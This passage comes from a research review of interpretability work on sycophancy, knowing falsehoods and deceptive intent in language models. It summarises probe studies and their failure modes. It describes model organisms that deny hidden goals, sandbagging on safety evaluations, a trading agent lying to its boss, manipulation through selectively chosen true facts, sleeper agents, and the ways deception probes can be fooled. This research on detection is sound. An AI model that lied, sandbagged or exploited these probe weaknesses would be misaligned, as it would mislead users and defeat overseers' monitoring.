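A closer test could copy the design of Noor's story. A user writes that they have cancelled a subscription, but a message that only the model can read reports that the cancellation failed. In the matched version, the user has also received the failure notice. Researchers could apply a probe trained on story characters to both conversations without refitting it, then patch activations from one version into the other and see whether the model starts or stops explaining the failure. A later section covers whether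 a model uses such a belief to persuade the user.

### When the user's belief moves the answer

Sycophancy is the reverse case, in which the user's belief changes what the model says. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions in which the user claimed to believe a particular wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This rate doesn't measure how often the user's claim made them abandon a correct answer, because a model guessing among four options would pick the user's answer a quarter of the time even if the prompt contained no opinion.

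Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4% in any model, but the rate was 13.6% higher on average when the user said "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same opinion to someone else with "they believe". Both prompts contain the opinion, so this difference comes from whose opinion it is.

Following an opinion can be reasonable, because other people's opinions are evidence, especially on uncertain questions. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three conditions: no opinion, a third party's opinion, and the same opinion from the user. It asked models for probabilities about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable, and measured shifts in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's stated probability.

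| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |

A shift of 0.62 would raise an estimate of 70% to about 81%, while a shift of 0.08 would raise it to about 72%. GPT-4o-mini mostly followed opinions regardless of who held them, and Llama-3.2-3B followed only the user's. Both models would have appeared sycophantic in a test that compared the user's opinion with no opinion.

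### Where the answer changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find where the shift occurs. This method applies a model's final step to the activations at an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model did not clearly favour either the correct answer or the user's. Around layers 16 to 19, it began to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did.

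Wang and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned. But they observe that with an opinion in the prompt, no layer strongly favoured the correct answer. The logit lens therefore doesn't show the model settling on the correct answer and then dropping it. It doesn't rule this out either, since a probe might recover the correct answer from directions that the final step doesn't use.

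They also patched activations at layer 32, the last layer. Substituting the activation from a prompt without an opinion lowered agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. However, the model's answer is almost determined by the last layer, so replacing the activation there is close to replacing the answer and gives little evidence of where the shift began.

For the same reason, their explanation of why expertise didn't matter is tentative. They found that prompts from beginners and professors produced overlapping activations at the last layer and concluded that the models don't encode expertise. But the models could have encoded it in earlier layers and dropped it by the last one, when they were about to output a single letter.

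### Agreement in written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for the sentence that changed the outcome. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks a question about tectonic plate boundaries. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model reasons correctly at first, but in its fifth sentence it brings up the tsunami and leans towards the user's answer.

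Duszenko calls such a sentence a *sycophantic anchor*. To find anchors, he had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before a sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct from before − share correct from after

If 16 of 20 continuations starting before the sentence are correct and 4 of 20 starting after it are correct, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The main analysis counted a sentence as an anchor if its importance was at least 0.5. Before testing for sycophancy, Duszenko checked that each model usually answered the question correctly when no one suggested an answer.

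Linear probes were 74% to 85% accurate, averaged over the two classes, at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that had committed the model to the correct answer. Their performance relative to a text-only baseline, a classifier that weights words by how distinctive they are, varied widely across models. These figures use a looser threshold of 0.2.

| Model | Probe | Text only | Difference in points |
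|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The probes' advantage on the two Qwen models was 3.1 and 5.1 points at the stricter threshold. Falcon combines the usual transformer design with a second kind of component, and Duszenko suggests the signal may be in the parts the probes didn't read. Nobody has checked this, and the figures fit equally well with Falcon having no signal beyond its words.

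Even on Llama, the only baseline the probe has beaten is a classifier that weighs words. A reader can tell from the sentence "I'm leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation" that the model is giving in. Comparing the probe with a language model given the same sentences would show whether the activations provide any information beyond the text.

The same issue affects the finding that sycophancy builds up as the model reasons. Probes at the end of the prompt scored 55% to 68%, and probes at the anchor scored 73% to 78%. Some of that rise may come from the anchor's words, which only the later probe can pick up. Not all of the earlier scores are close to chance, so some of the tendency may already be present when the reasoning starts.

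### One pathway or several

Models might agree with users in several internally different ways. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) tested three possibilities in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. The study ran 948 situations involving social pressure, written for the test, each with a neutral prompt and with a persona prompt for each kind of agreement.

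GPT-4o-mini identified the condition correctly 57.8% of the time from the replies alone. Linear probes separated the conditions perfectly from layer 14 onwards. This is unsurprising, because the persona was in the prompt and the probes could have recovered that instruction. Jain and colleagues also tested situations without personas, where the probes scored 96.7% at layer 18, but they acknowledge that this may reflect regularities in how the situations are worded.

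The three modes of agreement (approval-seeking, warmth and conflict avoidance) share a dominant direction and differ only in weaker ones. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that mode's effect on behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a mode's directions had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. Of the 96 attention heads examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to either of the others. In this one model, the results fit a largely shared pathway for agreement, with some variation, better than three separate pathways.

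The case for separating agreement from praise is stronger. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looks only at questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and argues that echoing a user's false claim and flattering the user are different behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that the two are separable inside models. It also finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of users' work, which a model can do without changing its position. A probe for agreement could therefore miss a chatbot that tells a novelist her weak draft is brilliant.

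### How agreement entrenches a false belief

Sycophancy moves the model's answer towards the user's belief, and it can also make the user more confident in that belief. Atwell and colleagues note that validating a user's incorrect judgements can spread misinformation and create echo chambers.

Suppose a user is 70% sure of a false claim and asks a chatbot whether it is true. She assumes that the chatbot answers "yes" to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true. When the chatbot answers "yes", her odds rise from 7:3 to 28:3, or about 90%. If she rephrases the question and treats a second "yes" as fresh evidence, she reaches 97%.

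If the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she said, its answers were not evidence, and she should still be 70% confident. Her reasoning was sound except that she assumed the chatbot's answers didn't depend on her own opinion. A rule that turns "the user thinks X" into "say X" is enough to mislead her in this way, even if the chatbot doesn't predict how its answer will affect her or have any goal for what she ends up believing.

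### Flattery as a habit and flattery as a means

The same praise could also come from a model that chose it for its effect. Finding a "strategic" direction in the activations wouldn't settle whether the model did so. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) predicts that adding a certain mixture of personality directions would make a model agree strategically, with praise and flattery. If that worked, it would show that the mixture produces an ingratiating style, which a model could have without trying to get anything from the user.

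An experiment could instead change whether flattery pays. Imagine a chatbot that comments on a novelist's draft and has instructions to earn a five-star rating. The draft stays the same in three versions of the conversation:

- The user has not yet given a rating.
- The user has already given five stars and cannot change the rating.
- A note in the system prompt says that this user gives high ratings after frank criticism and low ones after praise.

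If the flattery is a habit triggered by someone sharing their own work, it should be about the same in all three versions. If the chatbot flatters to earn the rating, the flattery should decline in the second version and be replaced by criticism in the third. A second chatbot with no rating to earn would be a control. If it also became more critical in the third version, it might just be giving the user the kind of feedback they seem to like.

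These versions differ in their text, so they could change the model's behaviour through some other cue. A stricter experiment would keep the conversation the same and edit the model's forecast of how the user will react to praise, from pleased to suspicious. To confirm that the edit had changed the forecast, researchers could have the model write the user's next message. They would then check whether the model gave less praise, and compare the result with edits along random directions and edits to an unrelated forecast, such as whether the user will reply at length.

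A habit can also be conditional. Training might have taught the model to stop praising people once a rating has arrived, even if the model makes no forecast. The third version is more informative because few training conversations probably included a user who punishes praise, so a learned habit is a less likely explanation for the model's behavior.

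## Detecting statements the model believes are false

A chatbot that calls a novelist's weak draft brilliant may be flattering them out of habit or to earn a good rating, and finding out which takes an experiment. It is often easier to establish that a chatbot has said something it treats as false, which is a *knowing falsehood*. Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research group FAR.AI, say a reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false, given everything earlier in the conversation.

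A knowing falsehood is a statement the model believes is false, whether or not it actually is, so an error the model sincerely passes on doesn't count. If a model wrongly believes that a shop has closed and tells a customer it is open, it has told a knowing falsehood even though the shop is open.

Suppose a chatbot tries to back up a user's photos, the software reports a failure, and the chatbot tells the user that the photos are safe. Anyone reading the transcript can label the reply as a statement the chatbot believes is false, and the label holds for any model that can understand the error message. Researchers can therefore label a transcript once and use it to train probes for many models. To label the chatbot's intention, they would also need to know why it gave that reply, since it could use the same words to reassure the user, hide its own mistake or just finish the task.

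### Truth directions

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell gave language models true and false statements and trained a small neural network to classify each statement as true or false from the model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and tried five layers in each, from the middle to the last. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning the vocabulary of one topic.

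Burns and co-authors looked for truth without using labels. They paired each statement with its opposite and trained a probe to give the pair consistent probabilities:

penalty = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

Here p is the probability that the statement is true, and q is the probability that its opposite is true. The first term is zero if p and q add up to one. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

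Marks and Tegmark then used linear probes on simple statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. The success of linear probes suggests that true and false statements separate along a direction in activation space, which *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) calls a *truth direction*.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did not generalise to negated statements, which were absent from its training data. The table shows one way this could happen.

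| Statement | True | City and country match |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

A classifier trained on the first two rows could use either column. If it learned to detect matching pairs, it would get the last two rows wrong. Later truth probes are also trained on negated statements, which removes this shortcut.

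Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a more general objection, which extra data of this kind doesn't answer. A probe can fit its training examples by tracking any property that coincides with truth in them. For simple facts about cities, that property could be "most people believe this", which would also satisfy Burns and co-authors' penalty. High accuracy on such facts therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks what the model believes.

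### Truth, obedience and likelihood

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put this objection to the test. They had three models answer factual questions, both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, whether or not the character would believe it.

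Many probes could separate the characters' answers from the assistant's, but the system prompt alone gives the label away in that comparison. In a stricter version, the researchers inserted both answers after the character's system prompt. They also built three tests in which a false answer has a property that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give another one.
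- **A character's belief.** The system prompt says, for instance, that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows the instruction, and the right one, "(13)", doesn't.

They rebuilt eight earlier probes. One, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

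| Probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, plain statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Truth probe, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.11 means the probe nearly always scored the obedient wrong answer as the truer one. This matters for detecting manipulation because a company may instruct its chatbot to push a product. If the chatbot lies to a customer to follow that instruction, a probe that tracks obedience could score the lie as honest.

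von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by training a new probe on additional cases where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since they had designed its training data to break exactly these links. The score of 0.98 with both answers under the same character's prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. But more confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the probe from Cooney and colleagues passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

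### Deciding what a model believes

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes a statement in a given context if any one of these is true:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the error message about the photos.
2. The model asserts the statement when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. To check, researchers remove the pressure from the prompt while changing as little else as possible.
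3. The model did well in training on data that it could predict well only by internalising that the statement is true. The data may come from the developer's original training or from researchers who trained in a hidden goal.

A lie is *contextual* if evidence in the conversation contradicts it, so the transcript is enough to label it. Otherwise it is *introspective*, and labelling it requires knowing something about the model. (Lies about well-known facts are a convenient middle case, since any competent model will know the facts.)

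The second criterion covers a case in which Qwen3.5-397B answered a question about prehistory with option C in all ten attempts. When the prompt added that the answer key listed D, the model argued for D without mentioning the key, although it had called C a very strong candidate in its hidden reasoning.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. Like the model trained to answer Alice wrongly, it may instead have changed its belief or learned to give the answer by reflex. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. If a probe fails to flag such a model's denials, the probe may be correct, because the model may not believe the denials are false.

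They therefore trained 13 model organisms that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in the reply. One was trained to believe that every user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On new questions where gender mattered only implicitly, the better of their two base models acted on the trained belief in 78% of cases.

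This check is somewhat circular. To prove that a model holds a belief it denies, researchers have to find evidence of that belief somewhere, so their tests exclude lies that leave no evidence. The check also favours detectors that read the model's written reasoning.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Contextual lies are much easier to collect than introspective ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a large and varied set of contextual lies and tested them on introspective lies. Their dataset, *Falsehoods in Broad Settings* (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each covering a different topic or format. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood.

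About three-quarters of the transcripts consist of a conversation from an existing dataset with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A "No" can be a truthful reply after a lie or a false one after an honest answer, so the word alone doesn't determine the label. Another 18% come from families in which models wrote their own lies, for example in deception games or under pressure. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned.

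The researchers used a second model's labels to estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the material is artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning. For nearly all the models they probed, every transcript was off-policy.

At test time, they often add a follow-up exchange themselves. The user asks "Did you respond truthfully?", and the researchers prefill the model's answer with "Yes." They then repeat this with "No." and subtract:

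contrast score = probe score after "Yes." − probe score after "No."

The contrast is the probe's score when the model answers "Yes." to a follow-up question about whether it told the truth, minus the score when it answers "No." If the model lied, "Yes." is false and "No." is true, so the contrast should be high. If the model was honest, it should be low. Subtracting also cancels anything that raises both scores equally. For example, if a probe gives 1 to a false follow-up answer and −1 to a true one, but adds 3 whenever the conversation is about money, then after a lie about money the scores are 4 and 2, and the contrast is 2, the same as it would be without the added 3.

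| Conversation | After "Yes." | After "No." | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the weather | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Honest answer about money | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Going by the "Yes." column alone, the honest answer looks more suspicious than the lie. The contrast ranks them correctly.

The comparison covered four probe designs, ranging from averaged linear probes to the *axial* probe, a small transformer that combines six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. The same probes also detect sabotage by software agents, but the introspective tests are more relevant to what a chatbot tells its users.

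Two of those tests used lies that nobody had trained into the models. On questions with a misleading answer key, the axial probe's scores separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. With a threshold set on the training data, the probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest answers in most of the models. In the two weakest models, it flagged at least 20% of the honest answers. The other test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. However, the researchers kept only answers that a judge model scored as clearly false or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

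### Denials of a hidden goal

The Bird Labs model is the clearest test of whether a probe can detect something the text doesn't reveal. The axial probe almost perfectly distinguished the model's false denials of its goal from the true denials of a copy without that goal, even with the written reasoning removed.

A second test compares one model's denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it doesn't have. For Bird Labs, the AUROC was 0.997. The questions in the two groups differ, so the probe might be responding to topics that came up in the model's training. Hollinsworth and colleagues could check this because the model pursues its goal only when a line in the system prompt marks the user as a business customer, and behaves normally for free users. When the line said "free", the AUROC for the same kind of comparison fell to 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials about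 Bird Labs. So the topic may explain part of the ranking, but not nearly all of it.

They ran the same test on seven model organisms from Cooney and colleagues. Those models have their goals in every conversation, so that check isn't possible with them. The table compares the axial probe with the model's *self-report*, which is how much more probability the model gives to "No" than to "Yes" when asked if it responded truthfully. The last column gives the probe's result when the previous turn contains an example of the hidden behaviour.

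| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Self-report | Probe, after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
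| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

Across all eight models, the probe's median AUROC is 0.908 and the self-report's is 0.913. At a 2% false-positive rate, the median recall is 40% for the probe and 39% for the self-report, so either method would miss most of the lies from a typical model in this group. These models carry information that distinguishes their lies, but in this test a trained probe recovered it no better than the model's own answer probabilities did.

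Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it is asked without any relevant context. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is *trained* to underperform, rather than that it does. Including a wrong maths answer earlier in the conversation raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93, which fits their explanation. But the denial then also contradicts evidence in the conversation, which makes it more like the contextual lies in the probe's training data.

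In these tests, the researchers kept only lies where the model had acknowledged the goal in its written reasoning, even though they removed that reasoning before applying the probe. The results therefore provide little evidence about a model that would deny a goal without ever stating it in its reasoning.

### Why earlier probes did worse

Cooney and colleagues got much weaker results on the same seven kinds of organism. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Their own probe had a median of 0.81 when a prompt told the model to lie about trivia, and 0.65 when the lying came from training. A probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, a method the next section covers, dropped from 0.85 to 0.52.

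To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, they gave the gender organisms' instructions as system prompts to models without the fine-tuning. Their own probe then reached 0.85, so its drop seems to have come from fine-tuning rather than from the subject of the lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to explain the difference with a comparison closer to the earlier setup, in which their axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the earlier probe had 0.75. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on answers about which country a city is in and used one layer at one token, while the axial probe was trained on the whole FIBS dataset and used six layers over many tokens. The honest comparison questions also differed, and the earlier figures were averaged over two base models instead of one.

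A single-layer linear probe trained on FIBS reached 0.86 at its best layer, so the axial design accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The remaining 0.11 could come from the data or from any of the other changes. Even this split favors the new data, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer. At the worst of the four deeper layers, the linear probe scored 0.74, no better than the earlier probe. The hidden goal also appears in the models' written reasoning, which was left in the conversation for this comparison. The median of 0.91 with the reasoning removed is therefore the safer figure for lies that the text doesn't reveal.

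### Changes in writing style

A probe may also fail because a model phrases its lies differently. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) put factual questions to four sizes of Gemma 3, with a system prompt telling the model to answer honestly or falsely. Linear probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly. Kumar then told the models to write in eight styles, including pirate, child, robot and academic.

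| Model size | Ordinary style | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The largest model's probe did no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probe had learned.

Kumar retrained the probes for two of the models with examples in four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. Style training accounted for only a small part of the rise from 0.485, because Kumar had also moved the 27-billion model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At the new layer, a probe with no style training already scored 0.921 on the four test styles, so style training added about 0.06. Sarcasm remained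 the hardest of the four, at about 0.93, perhaps because a sarcastic speaker says false things without meaning anyone to believe them.

It is also doubtful that these probes detect falsehood. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes flagged these as readily as the real lies. Kumar concludes that they detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it. When he applied the 27-billion-parameter model's probe to a dataset where the model's answers contradicted beliefs that researchers had estimated separately, the AUROC was 0.147. Training on more varied writing styles makes a probe more robust, but it doesn't fix labels that mark the instruction to deceive instead of false answers.

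### Misleading someone with true statements

Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are misleading but true. This leaves out many cases of manipulation, including the true remarks about plane crashes.

Suppose the storage-plan chatbot has access to last year's figures. Last year, 400 of the 40 million people on the free plan permanently lost photos, as did 50 of the 5 million on the paid plan, so the risk is 1 in 100,000 on both. A mother asks if the free plan is safe enough for pictures of her children. The chatbot replies that 400 people on the free plan permanently lost photos last year, that nobody can retake a picture of a child's first steps, and that the paid plan costs less than a cup of coffee a week.

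If each of these statements is true and the model treats them all as true, a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods should pass the reply. It should also pass the answer "Yes." to "Did you respond truthfully?", at least if the model takes the question literally. But the user concludes that the paid plan is safer, as the chatbot intended, although the model encodes that the risks are equal. The chatbot chose facts that would produce this belief and hid the comparison that would have corrected it.

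A more pointed follow-up question might help, such as whether the reply gave the auditor an accurate picture of the difference in risk. If the model recognized that its selection was misleading, "Yes" would be a knowing falsehood, and a probe might flag it if the probe worked on questions about the impression a reply gives. But the auditor would also need to suspect that the comparison was missing, and she could then look up the paid plan's figures and find the problem without a probe.

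## Detecting an intention to deceive

The storage-plan chatbot misled a mother without saying anything false, so a detector of false statements would miss the deception. A probe trained on intent might still flag the reply, because the chatbot selected true facts to make her believe something it treated as false. Such a probe is harder to build because a transcript rarely shows what the model was trying to achieve.

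### Pairing true sentences with an instruction to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors (2025) avoided this problem by telling the model what to intend. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and builds on it. The researchers use two system prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. After each prompt, they prefill the same true sentence, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They save the activations at the sentence's tokens and train a linear probe on them to predict which prompt was used.

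Because both prompts precede the same sentence, the probe can't use the sentence's truth to tell the two groups apart. Natarajan and colleagues also leave out the last five tokens, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the statement true or false. Any difference between the two groups has to come from the system prompt.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilds the original probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. It sets the threshold using 1,000 control samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and replies.

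The test scenarios were much more complex than the training sentences. In one, described by Smith and colleagues, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it could use for insider trading, against company policy. If it makes the trade, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. In another, the model conceals what it knows by deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In others, the model plays a deceptive character. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging, which is surprisingly good for a probe trained on one-line facts.

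The probe also flagged some completely honest responses. Follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect whether a model is recalling facts or making things up.

The training labels record which instruction the model received, and in every "deceptive" example the model has just processed a true statement. A high score could therefore mean that the model is trying to mislead someone, that someone has asked for deception, or that the model is playing a dishonest character. Kumar's probes, which were also trained on instructions to lie, had this problem. The insider-trading result is better evidence of intent because nobody tells the model to lie to its boss.

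### One direction or several

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the collection of facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. This is possible, but every fact appears after each of the two prompts, so the facts had little chance to affect the results. A probe that detected only the tone of an instruction would also depend heavily on the prompts.

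They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and partial truths, and trained a probe on each. The table compares the default pair with the best targeted pair for each test set. MASK is a benchmark of prompts that pressure the model to contradict statements it makes when not pressured.

| Test set | Default pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
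| Game in which the prompt asks for lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe using the same data they report. When they picked the best of the 16 probes on half of a test set, the same probe was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Luck therefore explains only part of the improvement. The researchers also chose one prompt pair on separate examples and used it everywhere, which gave 0.721, a fairer figure for a single general-purpose probe.

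Results on sandbagging can carry over poorly from one model to another. The original probe detected sandbagging very well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but probing Gemma 2 9B with the default prompts gave a score close to guessing.

The score of 0.374 on known facts is worse than guessing, so the default probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. In one example, the system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on "overt lie" prompts correctly did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role requires a lie. This resembles the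 truth probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, which scored wrong answers as true when the model gave them in obedience to instructions. A probe with this fault would be a bad monitor for a sales chatbot, since it could flag the chatbot for departing from a misleading script.

The named types of deception probably don't each have a separate direction. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores across all the test responses, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The probe for partial truths, the category closest to the storage-plan reply, belonged to a looser group with the probes for concealment and overt lies, where the average correlation was 0.53.

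The researchers also tested whether it helps to know the type of deception in advance. They told the model to deceive in each of the 16 ways, using new wording. The matching probe beat the default one in 12 cases but ranked among the top three probes in only eight. *AgentDecept* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that use software tools, with separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

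An auditor who is worried about selective truths should therefore test a probe on selective truths. But she would have to know what kind of deception to expect, and she probably won't if the manipulation is covert.

### Deception that nobody asked for

A deployed chatbot may deceive a user without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the model had done so.

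| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, reply | Instructed, reply | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Instructed, reply | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Spontaneous, reply | 0.981 |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, reply | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 0.604 |

Probes trained on instructed deception transferred to spontaneous deception, but transfer in the other direction worked better. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the obvious ones. The judge's noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on quirks of one setting.

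Probes trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did not transfer to spontaneous deception. They recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while guessing at random among the three labels would get 33%. Omission is closer than fabrication to manipulation with true statements.

Luikham also steered the model. Adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised the judge's average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. Luikham then subtracted directions in scenarios where the model had fabricated something unprompted. Subtracting the direction from instructed deception made 97% of the replies honest, and subtracting the one from spontaneous deception made 86% honest. Random directions made 35% honest, perhaps partly because some replies would have been honest on a second attempt anyway.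 There were few such scenarios, but the gap between the random directions and the other two is large.

Results from other models are mixed. In *Rift* (2026), researchers found a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it did not make Qwen2.5-1.5B lie. Subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. The researchers concluded that they could detect deception in these small models but could not control it this way.

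*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, subtracting its direction raised the rate at which the model denied knowing an answer from 5% to 70%, although the model still gave the answer in a separate check. Subtracting random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the paper's direction had no usable effect. An AI assistant labelled the replies, and nobody validated its labels.

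So steering can make some models conceal or invent things, but it doesn't show that they were aiming at a listener's belief.

### Reading intent before the answer begins

The idea of reading intent before the model writes anything comes from work by MacDiarmid et al. (2024) on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt that kept doing so after safety training. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes the method. Researchers give the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and take the difference between the activations. They then apply the resulting direction to the last token of a new prompt. The probes in MacDiarmid et al. detected sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99.

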